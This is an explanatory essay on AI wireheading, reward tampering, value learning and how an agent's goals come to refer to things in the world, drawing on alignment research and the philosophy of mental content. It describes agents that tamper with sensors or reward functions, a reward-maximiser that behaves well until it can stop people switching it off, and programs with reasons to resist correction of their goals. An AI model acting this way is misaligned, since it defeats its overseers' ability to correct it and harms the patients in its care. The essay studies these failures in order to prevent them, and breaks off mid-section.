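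Some people think a machine can't value anything outside itself, because any number it computes is a function of its sensory input. Hibbard's formula seems to support them, since U(h) depends only on the history h, which contains only the program's own actions and observations. On this view, a program that "values the boy's lungs" really values certain kinds of histories.

The program's estimate of how the boy is doing depends on what it did as well as on what it senses. Suppose it gets a reading of 97 percent. If it left the clip on the boy, the probability that the drug is working rises from 0.5 to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. If it moved the clip to the nurse, the probability stays at 0.5, because the reading would have been good anyway. Hibbard says his result doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau's because their agents' utility functions use only observations. Such a function can't account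 for the agent having blinded itself, because it ignores the agent's actions.

The program can even choose between two actions when it expects the same input after each. Suppose it is discharging the boy and can send him home with or without antibiotics. The clip comes off, so it will get no more readings either way. Its model predicts that he is more likely to recover with antibiotics, so it sends them, even though it will never find out whether he recovers. A program that valued good readings would have no preference. The case is like that of Parfit's stranger, whose cure fulfils the desire of someone who never hears of it.

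The objection is partly right. Two possible worlds might give the program exactly the same history, including its own actions, even though the boy recovers in one and dies in the other. The program must then make the same estimate in both, but this is a limit on what it knows. An agent with a utility function over states, as Everitt and Hutter define it, assigns a utility to each state of the world, then averages these utilities, weighted by the probability it gives each state. The world in which the boy recovers gets a 1 and the world in which he dies gets a 0, even if the program can't tell them apart. His mother can't tell either if the clerk mixes up the files, but her desire is still about him.

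The objection is stronger when the model is wrong. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, admits that his agents need an accurate model, but thinks that inaccurate ones lead to much simpler disasters than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. But some errors would look just like wireheading. Suppose that in the program's model, the reading always shows the boy's blood oxygen, wherever the clip is. Once the program has data showing that moving the clip improves the reading, it will rate moving the clip as good for the boy. It will then make the same choices as a program that values readings.

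One could tell these two programs apart by correcting their model of the clip. Once it understands what the clip does, a program that cares about the boy will move the clip back to him, while the other will leave it on the nurse. But the correction may be hard to make, because the program gets its evidence about the boy through the clip. A better model of the clip also wouldn't settle whether the variable the designer has in mind when writing "lungs" corresponds to the boy's lungs.

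### Which evaluator judges the future

Sensors are not the only thing a capable program could tamper with. Its utility function is also stored somewhere in the hospital's computers. If it could rewrite the function so that every outcome scores 1, whether it would want to depends on which version of the function it uses to judge the plan:

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U_now(o)

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U_later(o)

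U_now is the program's value function when it makes the choice, and U_later is its value function afterwards, which may depend on the choice. In the earlier example, the patient has a 90 percent chance of survival with penicillin and a 30 percent chance if the program does nothing. If the program keeps its function, it will give the penicillin. If it rewrites the function, it will value every outcome equally, and we assume that it then does nothing.

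| | Judged by its present function | Judged by the function it will have |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the function | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Rewrite the function | 0.3 | 1 |

A program that chooses actions by predicting its future score rewrites its value function to raise that score. A program that evaluates outcomes with its present function keeps that function, even though it also predicts that rewriting it would bring a score of 1. It gives that score no weight, just as a mother who wants her son to live gives no weight to the contentment she would get from the belief drug.

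Demski and Garrabrant describe the same contrast with a box that issues rewards. Engineers could make the box intelligent and have it punish any attempt to interfere with it, but an agent trying to get high output from the box would still want to take control of it. If the agent instead uses the box as it is now to score the expected outcomes of its plans, the box gives the plan to hack it a low score. Engineers then don't need the many patches they might otherwise try. *Stable Pointers to Value II* calls this the "easy problem of wireheading". The hard problem arises when the agent has to learn what a person wants, because it may then be able to manipulate that person.

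Hibbard proves a version of this for agents that can change themselves. An agent that could adopt any policy, including one with a different utility function, would keep its own. The proof assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that its environment can neither read nor change its program, and that it changes itself only for a strict improvement. Hibbard also gives an informal example using methamphetamine. From his model of the world, he predicts that if he became an addict, he would stop valuing his health and his relationship with his wife. He values them now, so he judges that future to be bad, whatever he would think of it as an addict.

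Hibbard notes that his proof doesn't depend on a model-based utility function and applies equally to an agent whose function adds up the rewards it receives. That agent doesn't choose to change the function, but it still uses the delusion box to produce the rewards. Ring and Orseau make the same point about Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is useful by its present standards. They say this safeguard wouldn't keep it from using the box.

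An agent that judges by its present function usually also has a positive reason to protect it. If the hospital's program values the boy's survival and expects to make more decisions about him, it will expect him to do worse under a successor that values something else. This reason is only instrumental. The program would give up its utility function if a surgeon agreed to save the boy in exchange, and it would be indifferent to a replacement that treated him equally well. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a 2016 result by Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Hutter that self-modification is harmless exactly when an agent evaluates futures with its current utility function. "Harmless" here means harmless by that function's standards. The program therefore has the same reason to resist designers who want to correct a mistake in the function as it has to resist a vandal.

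### Learning a utility function from rewards

So far the designer has had to write the utility function, which is often too difficult. Everitt and Hutter point out that a designer may have only a vague idea of the goal, such as making people happy, and that the function has to work on the agent's representation of the world. If that representation is a neural network, the designer may not be able to read it. Rewards avoid both problems, since the designer only has to score what the agent does, but they give the agent an incentive to wirehead.

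Dewey's value learner is a compromise in which, as *value learners and wireheading* describes it, the agent has a probability distribution over possible utility functions and updates it from its interaction history. Such an agent cannot easily judge the future by its present values. Everitt and Hutter consider an agent that always maximises its current best guess about the true function. It would foresee that learning will change its guess and that it will then pursue something different, so it would try not to learn and might even remove its ability to learn. A value learner therefore has to judge outcomes by what it will have learned by the time they occur, which gives it a reason to influence the evidence.

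Everitt and Hutter's *value reinforcement learning* treats rewards as evidence about the true utility function. The value of an action is

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × P(r | s) × C(u | s, r) × u(s)

where P(r | s) is the probability that the agent's sensor reports reward r in state s, and C(u | s, r) is the probability that u is the true utility function, given that report.

Averaging over the utility functions that fit its observed rewards does not, by itself, make an agent behave differently from one that maximises reward. If the agent receives a reward of 1 in some state, it discards every utility function that doesn't assign that state a 1. The remaining functions all assign it a 1, so their average is 1. In the same way, the average always equals whatever reward the sensor reports.

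A chess example shows how an agent can manufacture evidence for the utility function that is easiest to satisfy. A program can reach a neutral position or lose, and it can also fix its reward sensor at any value. It assigns a probability of two-thirds to losing being worth −1 and one-third to losing being worth 1, and it is certain that the neutral position is worth 0. If it loses on purpose with its sensor stuck at 1, it will observe a reward of 1 in a lost position, which rules out the hypothesis that losing is bad. This plan therefore has a value of 1, and the program prefers it to the neutral position.

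To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter allow an action only if the agent's two ways of predicting rewards agree about every state the action might lead to. One prediction comes from what it knows about its sensor, and the other from its beliefs about the utility function:

P(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r.

In the lost position, the program's beliefs about utility give a reward of 1 a probability of one-third. With the sensor stuck at 1, the probability is 1, so the rule forbids that action. If the program loses with an honest sensor, the expected utility is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is worse than 0, so it doesn't lose on purpose. For the permitted actions, the value function reduces to

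V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × C(u) × u(s).

The formula no longer includes the reward, so the agent ranks its options by their effects on the world, using its current beliefs about utility. It can still learn from the rewards it gets. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking whether there is milk in the fridge. Seeing milk should change your belief about whether there is any, but deciding to look or holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes should not.

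The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It assumes that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor is accurate, that the rule permits at least one action, and that the sensor stays accurate unless the agent tampers with it. Finding beliefs that satisfy the agreement assumption is an open problem in general. Every candidate utility function must also be about the inner state, because a function that values the sensor's report always fits the rewards perfectly, whether or not the agent has tampered. The rule doesn't forbid all tampering. In the neutral position, it would allow the agent to leave the sensor stuck at 0, since the program expected a 0 there anyway. The proof shows that the agent has nothing to gain from such a change, but not that it will never make one.

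Everitt and Hutter also ran a toy simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor conditions. The reward-maximising agent always went to a state where the sensor was stuck at the maximum. Under most settings, the rule left the other agent only honest states to choose from.

### Tampering with the function and tampering with its input

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues treat the two problems together. They ask when tampering with the reward process becomes an instrumental goal, distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs, and describe design principles for preventing each.

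Their tool is the causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show what affects what, with separate nodes for the agent's decisions and its score. An agent has an instrumental reason to control something only if its decision can affect that thing and that thing can affect its score. In the hospital, the designer wants the program to use the path that runs from its decision to the boy's lungs, then to the reading and the score. But a second path runs from the decision to the position of the clip, then to the reading and the score, and a third runs from the decision to the stored reward function, then to the score. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains that the proposed solutions remove causal links from such diagrams so that the agent has no instrumental reason to control the wrong things.

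To remove the path through the stored function, the program can score future outcomes with the function it has now. Changes to the stored copy then no longer affect the score it is planning for. The path through the clip remains if the present function takes readings as its input. The program has to score the boy's condition instead, as inferred from its model. A designer therefore has to get two separate choices right. If the program's model is accurate and it still needs the readings, the combinations work out like this:

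| | Scores plans with its present function | Predicts the score it will get later |
|---|---|---|
| The function takes readings | Moves the clip and keeps the function | Moves the clip or rewrites the function, whichever is easier |
| The function takes the boy's condition | Leaves both alone | Rewrites the function |

The survey also lists feedback tampering, in which an agent influences the users whose judgements train its reward model. A program could do this without modifying any hardware.

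Recent formal work mostly concerns agents that maximise the reward they receive. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a proof that such an agent will rewire its reward whenever it can, whatever it believes about the state of the world. The proof assumes that the reward from tampering exceeds every genuine reward, and the conclusion follows almost immediately. If the hospital capped the program's reward at 1, so that tampering couldn't yield more than the best hour of honest work, the proof wouldn't apply. Ring and Orseau's argument would still apply, because it requires only that the average honest reward be below the maximum.

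*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) takes the argument further. A reward-maximiser that could write to the memory location where its reward is stored would want to keep doing so, and therefore to stop people from switching it off. If it expected them to notice, it would have a reason to behave well until it was powerful enough to stop them interfering. Ring and Orseau reached a related conclusion in 2011 by letting the environment alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, where the only alternative to the agent is a "simpleton" program that always shows itself a reward of 0, the ideal reward-maximiser with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code. Once it controls its reward, all it can still gain from the world is continued operation. Both arguments assume an agent that maximises reward by definition, and whether training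 produces such agents is a separate question.

Limiting how much reward an agent wants may not stop it from tampering with the reward signal. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studied agents in small simulated worlds, where rewards were bounded and agents could reach a point of satiation. It reports that, in a task called DoorKey, agents solved 71 of 80 runs when they could not tamper with the reward and 2 of 80 when they could. In a harder task, they solved 20 of 20 runs without the tampering action and none of 20 with it. A small penalty for each use of the action made little difference, since agents then solved 3 of 20 DoorKey runs. The experimenters put the tampering action within easy reach, which made tampering much more inviting than it would be with a guarded sensor. But the results are what one would expect if the limit applies to how much reward an agent wants while reward is still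 its goal, because an agent that can satisfy itself by tampering has no need to open the door.

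## How a goal picks out something in the world

A program that values clear lungs in its model of the boy has no reason to move the clip off his finger. But "lungs" is only the name of a variable, and a programmer could rename it "x7" without changing what the program does. Something besides the name has to make that variable stand for the boy's lungs.

### The pointers problem

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, describes this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He represents a person as an agent that maximises expected utility using a causal model of the world. A few of the model's variables are observations, such as the light reaching the agent's eyes. The rest are *latent variables*, which the agent infers from its observations. Trees, cars and other people are latent variables. Atoms are too, since a video of a tree doesn't show where each of its atoms is. The agent's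 utility function, u, can depend on any of these variables, but a human's would depend mostly on the latent ones.

People care about the actual values of these variables even if they never learn them, as with Parfit's stranger. But the input to u can't be a complete physical description of the world, because people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. The inputs are high-level things such as friends and happiness, and people can be wrong about which high-level things exist.

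Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, a machine that tried to help would have nothing to act on. That may not matter if ghosts are a minor interest. But if the person keeps promises and tells the truth because they believe doing otherwise would hurt the ghosts of their ancestors, then even they may not know what they want once the ghosts are taken away.

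When a want uses a concept that matches a pattern in the world, there is a fact about whether the want is fulfilled. The concept "tree", for example, matches a pattern that occurs all over the Earth. An alien with a very different model of the world could notice the pattern too, because examining one tree helps to predict what others are like. Wentworth says that values make sense only within a person's model of the world, so it is a type error to talk about their "actually being satisfied". This is too strong as a general claim, and he qualifies it later in the essay.

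The *pointers problem* is to specify which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in a given model, and what "correspond" means. Without an answer, a machine meant to help someone must either use the person's model and inherit its mistakes, or use a better model that may not contain the things the person values.

### The hidden genocide and the people one will never meet

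Wentworth imagines an AI that tries to learn what someone values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, there is a genocide in an obscure country. If none of the pictures show it, the person ranks that world as high as a peaceful one. In another world, the pictures include news reports of mass graves, and the person ranks it low. The AI then looks for a utility function that fits the rankings. "No mass graves in the news" fits all of them, while "no genocide" fails wherever the killing went unreported. The AI may conclude that the person prefers genocides to stay out of the news.

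The agent could instead describe its possible actions and ask the person to rank them. This would work for a person with an accurate model of the world and unlimited time to think. Real people can't foresee all the effects of an action, and their model may not include the action. Wentworth suggests, for example, that genetic engineering might not have fitted into the worldview of premodern thinkers.

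Watching what people do has a different limitation. Suppose the mother values her son's recovery and also the happiness of a stranger whom she will never meet:

u = u₁(her son) + u₂(the stranger)

If nothing she can do affects the stranger, the expected value of u₂ is the same for every action, so it makes no difference to her choice. She would act the same way if she were indifferent to him or wanted him to be miserable. No test like the belief drug is possible, because nobody can offer her a choice that affects him. An observer can only ask what she would do if she could affect him, and rely on her answer.

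### Teaching a machine what a bridge is

Learning from labelled examples causes much the same problem as learning from rankings. In the bridge-building example from Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II*, the system could fool a classifier of camera images with a video, which is a simple delusion box. The engineers can add videos labelled "not a bridge" to the training examples. But they would have to think of every such trick in advance, because the rest of the system may keep learning after the classifier is fixed.

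A classifier that takes the system's world model as its input may reject even tricks that nobody has thought of, but the model can also include the people who labelled the examples. The system might therefore arrive at either of two hypotheses about its goal:

- *Bridge*: someone is successfully building a bridge.
- *Labelled*: this is one of the situations that people labelled as bridge-building when they trained this system.

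Suppose the labellers get two of 100 examples wrong, mistaking a dam for a bridge and missing a real bridge in fog. *Bridge* then fits 98 of the labels and *Labelled* fits all 100. Without those mistakes, both would fit all 100. *Labelled* always fits the labels at least as well as *Bridge*, because it describes where the labels came from.

A learner can allow for some mistakes. If it expects 2 percent of labels to be wrong, *Bridge* gives this set of labels a probability of 0.98⁹⁸ × 0.02², or about 1 in 18,000, while *Labelled* gives it a probability of 1. Suppose the learner also halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of length, as AIXI does. *Bridge* then gets more weight than *Labelled* if it is at least 15 bits shorter, which it may well be. With 1,000 examples and the same error rate, it would have to be at least 142 bits shorter, so more labels of the same kind make the problem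 worse. If the labellers never made a mistake, the two hypotheses would fit equally well with any number of examples, and only their length would matter.

The two hypotheses lead to very different behaviour. A new bridge isn't one of the recorded examples, so a system that had learned *Labelled* would have no reason to build one. A commenter on Demski's essay considers a looser version, in which the goal is whatever causes people to include something among the examples. A system with that goal might create scenes designed to deceive the labellers.

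Negative examples can't rule out *Labelled* in the way they rule out the video. A video with the label "not a bridge" counts against the camera-based classifier because that classifier answers "bridge". No example can count against *Labelled* in this way, because it would have to both have the label "bridge" and not have it.

Demski proposes that people should also give feedback on the system's hypotheses. They could, for example, classify cases set in imaginary worlds that contain no labellers. Suppose one case describes a sound bridge across a river. *Bridge* implies that this is bridge-building and *Labelled* implies that it isn't, so a person can distinguish the two hypotheses by saying that it is. The system must use this answer to judge what each hypothesis implies about the imaginary world. If it just adds the answer to its labels, a version of *Labelled* that covers imaginary cases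 will fit the answer too. Demski isn't sure exactly how the feedback should work. It would also require the system to explain its model in terms that people understand, which he regards as a large problem in itself.

### When a better model replaces the old one

Even a goal that at first refers to the right variable can stop referring to it when the agent improves its model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, its utility function may have nothing to apply to. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an *ontology* is the agent's model of what exists.

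An agent whose utility function depends only on its observations avoids an ontological crisis, because its sensors stay the same when its model of the world changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because the agent might then manipulate the signals its sensors receive.

He instead proposes translating the new model's states into the old model's. Let φ(t | s) be the probability that state s of the new model corresponds to state t of the old one. The new utility function is then

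U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t).

To find φ, he looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other. Translating a state of the new model into the old one, predicting the result of an action there, and translating that result back should give roughly what the new model predicts. The two models should also make matching predictions about what the agent will see. A computer program adjusts the translations to make the total mismatch as small as it can.

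His test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best of ten runs of the program gave the translation below. The last column, which isn't in the paper, applies the same translation to an agent whose goal was to stand in the third of the four cells.

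| New cell | Old cell | Utility, if the goal was old cell 4 | Utility, if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. The other goal is less clear, because the third cell from the left is also the one next to the right end in a corridor of four cells, but not in a corridor of five. The translation gives full utility to the cell next to the right end and half to the third from the left. If the designer had meant the third from the left, this would be the wrong result, and no one could detect the error from the two models alone, because neither includes what the designer meant.

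De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. The method applies only to models with a finite number of states, and it takes too much computation for large ones. It also gives an answer in every case, because φ assigns every new state to a mixture of old ones. If the old model included ghosts, the method would still translate the new states into states of happy or unhappy ghosts, when the right response might be to stop and ask.

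Demski suggests retraining the classifier on the original examples whenever the model changes. The bridge-building system would then work out what the old examples look like in its new model. This avoids the need for a translation, but each round of retraining is another chance for the classifier to learn *Labelled*.

### Twin Earth

Philosophers ask more generally what makes any inner state about one thing and not another. In 1975, Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ. In his example, a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth both ask for "water" in 1750, before anyone knew its chemistry. Nothing in their minds differs, but Putnam held that the first man's word refers to H₂O and the second man's to XYZ. Many philosophers say the same of the two men's thoughts and desires.

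Suppose a hospital on Twin Earth runs an exact copy of the treatment program. The children there get a disease with the same symptoms, oxygen readings and drug responses as pneumonia, but a different microbe causes it. If Putnam is right, the two programs' goals are to cure different diseases, although neither goal refers to the program itself. An engineer couldn't find this difference by reading every number in the programs' memories, because it depends on which microbe infects the patients.

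A simpler case is a thermostat that closes a switch when the room is cold. If the switch runs a heater, the thermostat keeps the room warm, but if it runs an air conditioner, the thermostat makes a cold room colder. To know what the thermostat is for, we have to look outside it, at what the switch controls.

### Causes and functions

On a crude causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains why this can't be right. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and thinks "cat". Since a fox caused her thought, the theory implies that thoughts of this kind mean "a cat or a small fox", so she made no mistake. On this theory nobody could make a mistake, because any cause of a thought would become part of what it was about.

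If the hospital program's "lungs clear" variable can go up either because the boy recovers or because the clip is on a nurse's finger, then on the crude theory it means "the boy's lungs are clear or the clip is on a nurse". Moving the clip to a nurse would then fulfil the program's goal.

Better causal theories count only certain causes, such as those that operated while the system was learning. If the clip was always on a patient during training, the variable stands for something about patients. A program trained on Earth and shipped to Twin Earth would then have the goal of curing the Earth disease, and would mistake the local disease for it. But training alone doesn't determine which cause in the chain the variable stands for, since the boy's lungs, his blood oxygen and the readings all caused it to change.

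Other philosophers hold that a state represents what it has the function of tracking, and that a thing's function is usually whatever evolution or learning selected it for. This allows for error, because a thing can fail to perform its function. For example, some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them down towards low-oxygen mud, where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them will lead them up to their deaths. The philosopher Fred Dretske saw that whether the bacteria's magnets are then in error depends on their function. They are if their function is to indicate low-oxygen mud, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

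Dretske answered that a creature represents the distant thing if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. In the hospital example, this suggests training the program to recognise the boy's condition from X-rays, blood tests and a nurse's notes as well as the clip, and letting it learn to use new instruments. Its variable would then not correspond to any fixed list of readings. Philosophers dispute whether this settles what the variable represents, but it would at least make the program harder to fool through a single sensor.

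Ruth Millikan looks instead at the part of the system that *uses* the representation. A frog flicks its tongue at small, dark, moving things. The tongue does its job only if the frog's signal matches the presence of food, since reflected light and retinal images don't feed a frog. In the same way, the program's treatments work only if its variable matches the state of the boy's lungs, which is a reason to say that the variable is about his lungs.

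Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu shows how Millikan's theory can go wrong. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation makes some of them enjoy seeing red. Every morning, these kimu climb the nearest hill to look at the sunrise or at red flowers, and so avoid predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it keeps them away from the snorf. It seems obvious that the kimu want to see red, but on Millikan's theory their inner state represents a place free of snorf. Similarly, if a hospital kept one version of the program because that version's patients went home sooner, the theory might imply that the program's variable means "ready to go home", whatever its designers intended.

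*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) applies function-based theories to AI systems and addresses two objections: that these theories struggle with creatures that have no evolutionary history, and that they leave content indeterminate. The first is less of a problem for trained systems because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many of these theories allow functions to come from learning. Designers can also give a machine a function, but that function is a poor guide to what the machine will do. A program designed to cure the boy still has that function when it moves the clip to the nurse, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood. A designer who asks what the program is aiming at usually wants to know what it will try to bring about, and can't determine that from its designed function.

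### The best interpretation

A third group of theories starts from how a system behaves. In 1974, David Lewis asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believes and desires. Donald Davidson had asked a similar question the year before, but allowed the interpreter to use only the person's behaviour. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, states one classic principle for interpreting a system, which is roughly that it desires p when it acts in ways that would bring about p if its beliefs were true.

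On this view, what an agent believes and what it would choose across many cases like the belief drug largely determine what its goal is about. Its choices in such cases are therefore more than evidence of the goal. For example, one program's goal is about the boy because the program would move the clip back once it understood what the clip does. An interpreter who looked only at behaviour would probably say that the programs on Earth and Twin Earth share the goal of curing whatever disease causes these symptoms.

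Chalmers sorts most theories by whether they rely on *information*, meaning what a state correlates with, or on *use*, meaning what it makes the system do. Information-based theories work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use-based theories handle abstract concepts better but often leave several interpretations open. Philosophers increasingly combine the two.

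Researchers who study neural networks also use both kinds of evidence. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and found that they could tell from its internal activity whether a given square held a black piece, which is evidence from information. They then changed the activity to the pattern for a white piece, and the network made moves that suited a white piece on that square. This is evidence from use, and it makes a much stronger case that the pattern stands for the board.

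We can find such a pattern without knowing whether it is part of a goal. Chalmers points out that an AI system that believes an earthquake has happened is very different from one whose goal is for an earthquake to happen, although both represent an earthquake. Similarly, activity that represents the boy's death might be part of a prediction, a fear or a plan.

Theories of meaning built around people may also not suit machines. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) gives the example of theories on which an utterance's meaning depends on what the speaker intends to communicate. If an AI system has no intentions, its words must get their meaning in another way, perhaps from its programmers' intentions. If AI systems become different enough from people, one theory may not cover both.

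### Wanting milk

A goal can refer to the right thing and still leave out something that matters. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, describe Millie, who is eating a cookie and says she wants to drink milk, but that the milk in the refrigerator is spoiled. She doesn't drink it. On the standard view of fulfilment, drinking the spoiled milk would fulfil her desire to drink milk.

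Grant and Phillips-Brown argue that she has no such desire. People are disposed to do what they believe will fulfil their desires, and Millie isn't disposed to drink the spoiled milk, though she knows it is the only milk available. Her report that she wants to drink milk is still true. They compare her with Brigitte, who lives just outside Paris and tells people at a London party that she lives in Paris. Brigitte has to take her claim back when pressed, but Millie doesn't have to take hers back when someone points out that she wants fresh milk, because she wants both.

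A critic could say that spoiled milk *would* fulfil Millie's desire for milk, and that she refuses it because she has a stronger desire not to be sick. On either view, "Millie drinks milk" is a bad goal to give a robot that serves her, because it permits something she would refuse. Specifying what "milk" refers to doesn't help, since spoiled milk is milk. The mother's "I want my son to recover" is also true but incomplete, and a program that treated it as her whole goal could ignore how he recovers and what he suffers or loses along the way.

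### Natural latents

If two agents with different models were sure to share certain concepts, a designer could use those concepts to specify a goal. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that this happens under certain conditions. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

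- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Once an agent knows Λ, X₁ provides no further help in predicting X₂.
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

The main example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Either of two well-separated chunks of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of how molecules are moving in one chunk give no further information about the other. The bias of a die is approximately natural between the first 500 rolls and the next 500, since either batch gives nearly the same estimate of the bias.

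According to the theorem, if Alice's variable is natural, it is a function of any variable Bob uses that also mediates between X₁ and X₂. Whatever X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through Bob's variable, and they have Alice's variable in common because she can read it off either one. So Bob's variable must contain Alice's, perhaps along with other things. If Bob's variable is natural too, each is a function of the other.

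The converse also holds. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ accounts for everything it shares with X₂. For Alice's guarantee to cover every variable Bob might choose, her variable must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and, by the same reasoning, also a function of X₂ alone. This is the redundancy condition, so only natural latents come with the guarantee.

The results still hold approximately when the conditions are only nearly met. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The second batch is almost always enough to determine the majority in the first. The average remaining uncertainty is about 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a single flip of a fair coin. The theorem then implies that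 knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

In the hospital, the two observables might be the boy's chest X-ray and what a doctor hears through a stethoscope. Suppose each reveals how severe his infection is, and that severity explains everything the two have in common. If the program makes the same predictions about both as the doctor does, then any variable in its model that fully explains the connection between them must contain the severity, even if its programmers knew nothing about pneumonia.

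This is a partial answer to the pointers problem. The theorem guarantees that the variable contains the severity, but an engineer still has to find it among the variable's other contents. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* adds that the program's goal must then use this variable directly. A program could track "what humans call severe" without its goal depending on how ill anyone is. Natural latents also don't always exist. In the exact case, one exists only if some quantity can be worked out with certainty from either observable, and the observables are independent once that quantity is known.

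Another difficulty, raised by commenters on this research, is that even if "good" is a natural concept, "seems good but is actually bad" may be one too. A network could represent some mixture of the two, and a designer would have to separate them. Labels from people wouldn't do this reliably, since people label as good whatever seems good to them. If a bridge looks sound but has a hidden crack, they will label it sound, and *Labelled* will fit their answer better than *Bridge* does. One commenter expects this problem to be easy to solve for "diamond" and much harder for "human values".

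Some concepts may also depend on the kind of mind that has them. In a comment on *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's yearly account of his research, a reader argues that love and humour may be natural concepts for people but not for an AI system with a different architecture. The reader also thinks the theory generalises from too few examples and lumps together particular objects, such as one tree, with categories, such as trees. In *The Plan*, Wentworth describes natural latents as a foothold and says that his main focus shifted in 2025 to finding the next one. The theory identifies what information different minds will share, but it explains much less about how they will represent that information or what laws connect the variables.

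*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), written by someone learning the theory, complains that the theory's developers keep reusing a few examples, such as gases, dogs, trees and biased coins, and are too vague about how the mathematics applies to them. They very rarely discuss friendship, loyalty or goodness, although much of the debate about machines and human values concerns such concepts. The essay proposes test cases including balls, oranges, an enclosed gas, dogs in general, one dog called Fido, monogamy and consciousness, and leaves working them out for later. A reader suggested adding chairs but worried that they wouldn't qualify, because a stool and an airplane seat may have nothing in common except that one person can sit on them.

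## Another person's wellbeing as the goal

Wellbeing is harder to define than temperature, but a machine that looks after someone needs some definition of it. Suppose the mother herself falls ill with a lung disease that leaves her too breathless to climb the stairs, and the hospital sends a robot carer to her home. The robot's designer has written "her wellbeing" as its goal. That could mean that she says she is content, that she feels pleasure, that she gets what she wants, or that she has what is good for a person whether or not she wants it, such as health and friends.

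A designer may settle for a person's answers to a wellbeing questionnaire because they are by far the easiest thing to record. Hardly anyone, however, believes that wellbeing consists in giving cheerful answers. Philosophers do defend the other three meanings of wellbeing, in the hedonist, desire and objective-list theories.

### Three things the carer could do

The carer can cure her, which takes six months of unpleasant treatment. It can give her a sedative that makes her say she is content whenever anyone asks, though she feels very little. Or it can talk to her every evening until she wants less. At present she has ten wants, including to sing in her choir again. A cure would fulfil seven. On the sedative she would still have all ten, but only her wants for morning tea and the radio would be fulfilled. The evening talks would leave her wanting only the tea and the radio.

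| What the goal measures | Cure | Sedative | Evening talks | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often she says she is content | 70% | 100% | 90% | Sedative |
| Her pleasure, out of 10 | 6 | 2 | 5 | Cure |
| The share of her later wants that are fulfilled | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 2 | Evening talks |
| Her fulfilled wants minus her frustrated ones | 4 | −6 | 2 | Cure |
| The share of her present wants that are fulfilled | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | Cure |
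| Her health | Good | Poor | Poor | Cure |

The figures are only illustrative, and the cure does well partly because the list of actions is short. A drug that made her feel wonderful all day would give her more pleasure than the cure. A carer that aimed only at her health would have reason to treat her against her will.

The evening talks score higher on the share of later wants fulfilled because they remove eight frustrated wants. If the carer instead subtracts frustrated wants from fulfilled ones, the cure scores higher, with a balance of 4, but the talks still raise the mother's balance from −6 to 2. That measure has another weakness. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, discusses a case from Parfit in which someone injects you with an addictive drug that makes you wake every morning with an intense desire for another dose, and gives you all the doses you will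 need. Neither the desire nor the injection feels good or bad. If the carer did this to the mother and left her lungs alone, she would have 365 more fulfilled wants in a year and a balance of 2 + 365 − 8 = 359, compared with 4 for the cure. Parfit found it implausible that the addiction would benefit anyone.

### Inside her and outside the carer

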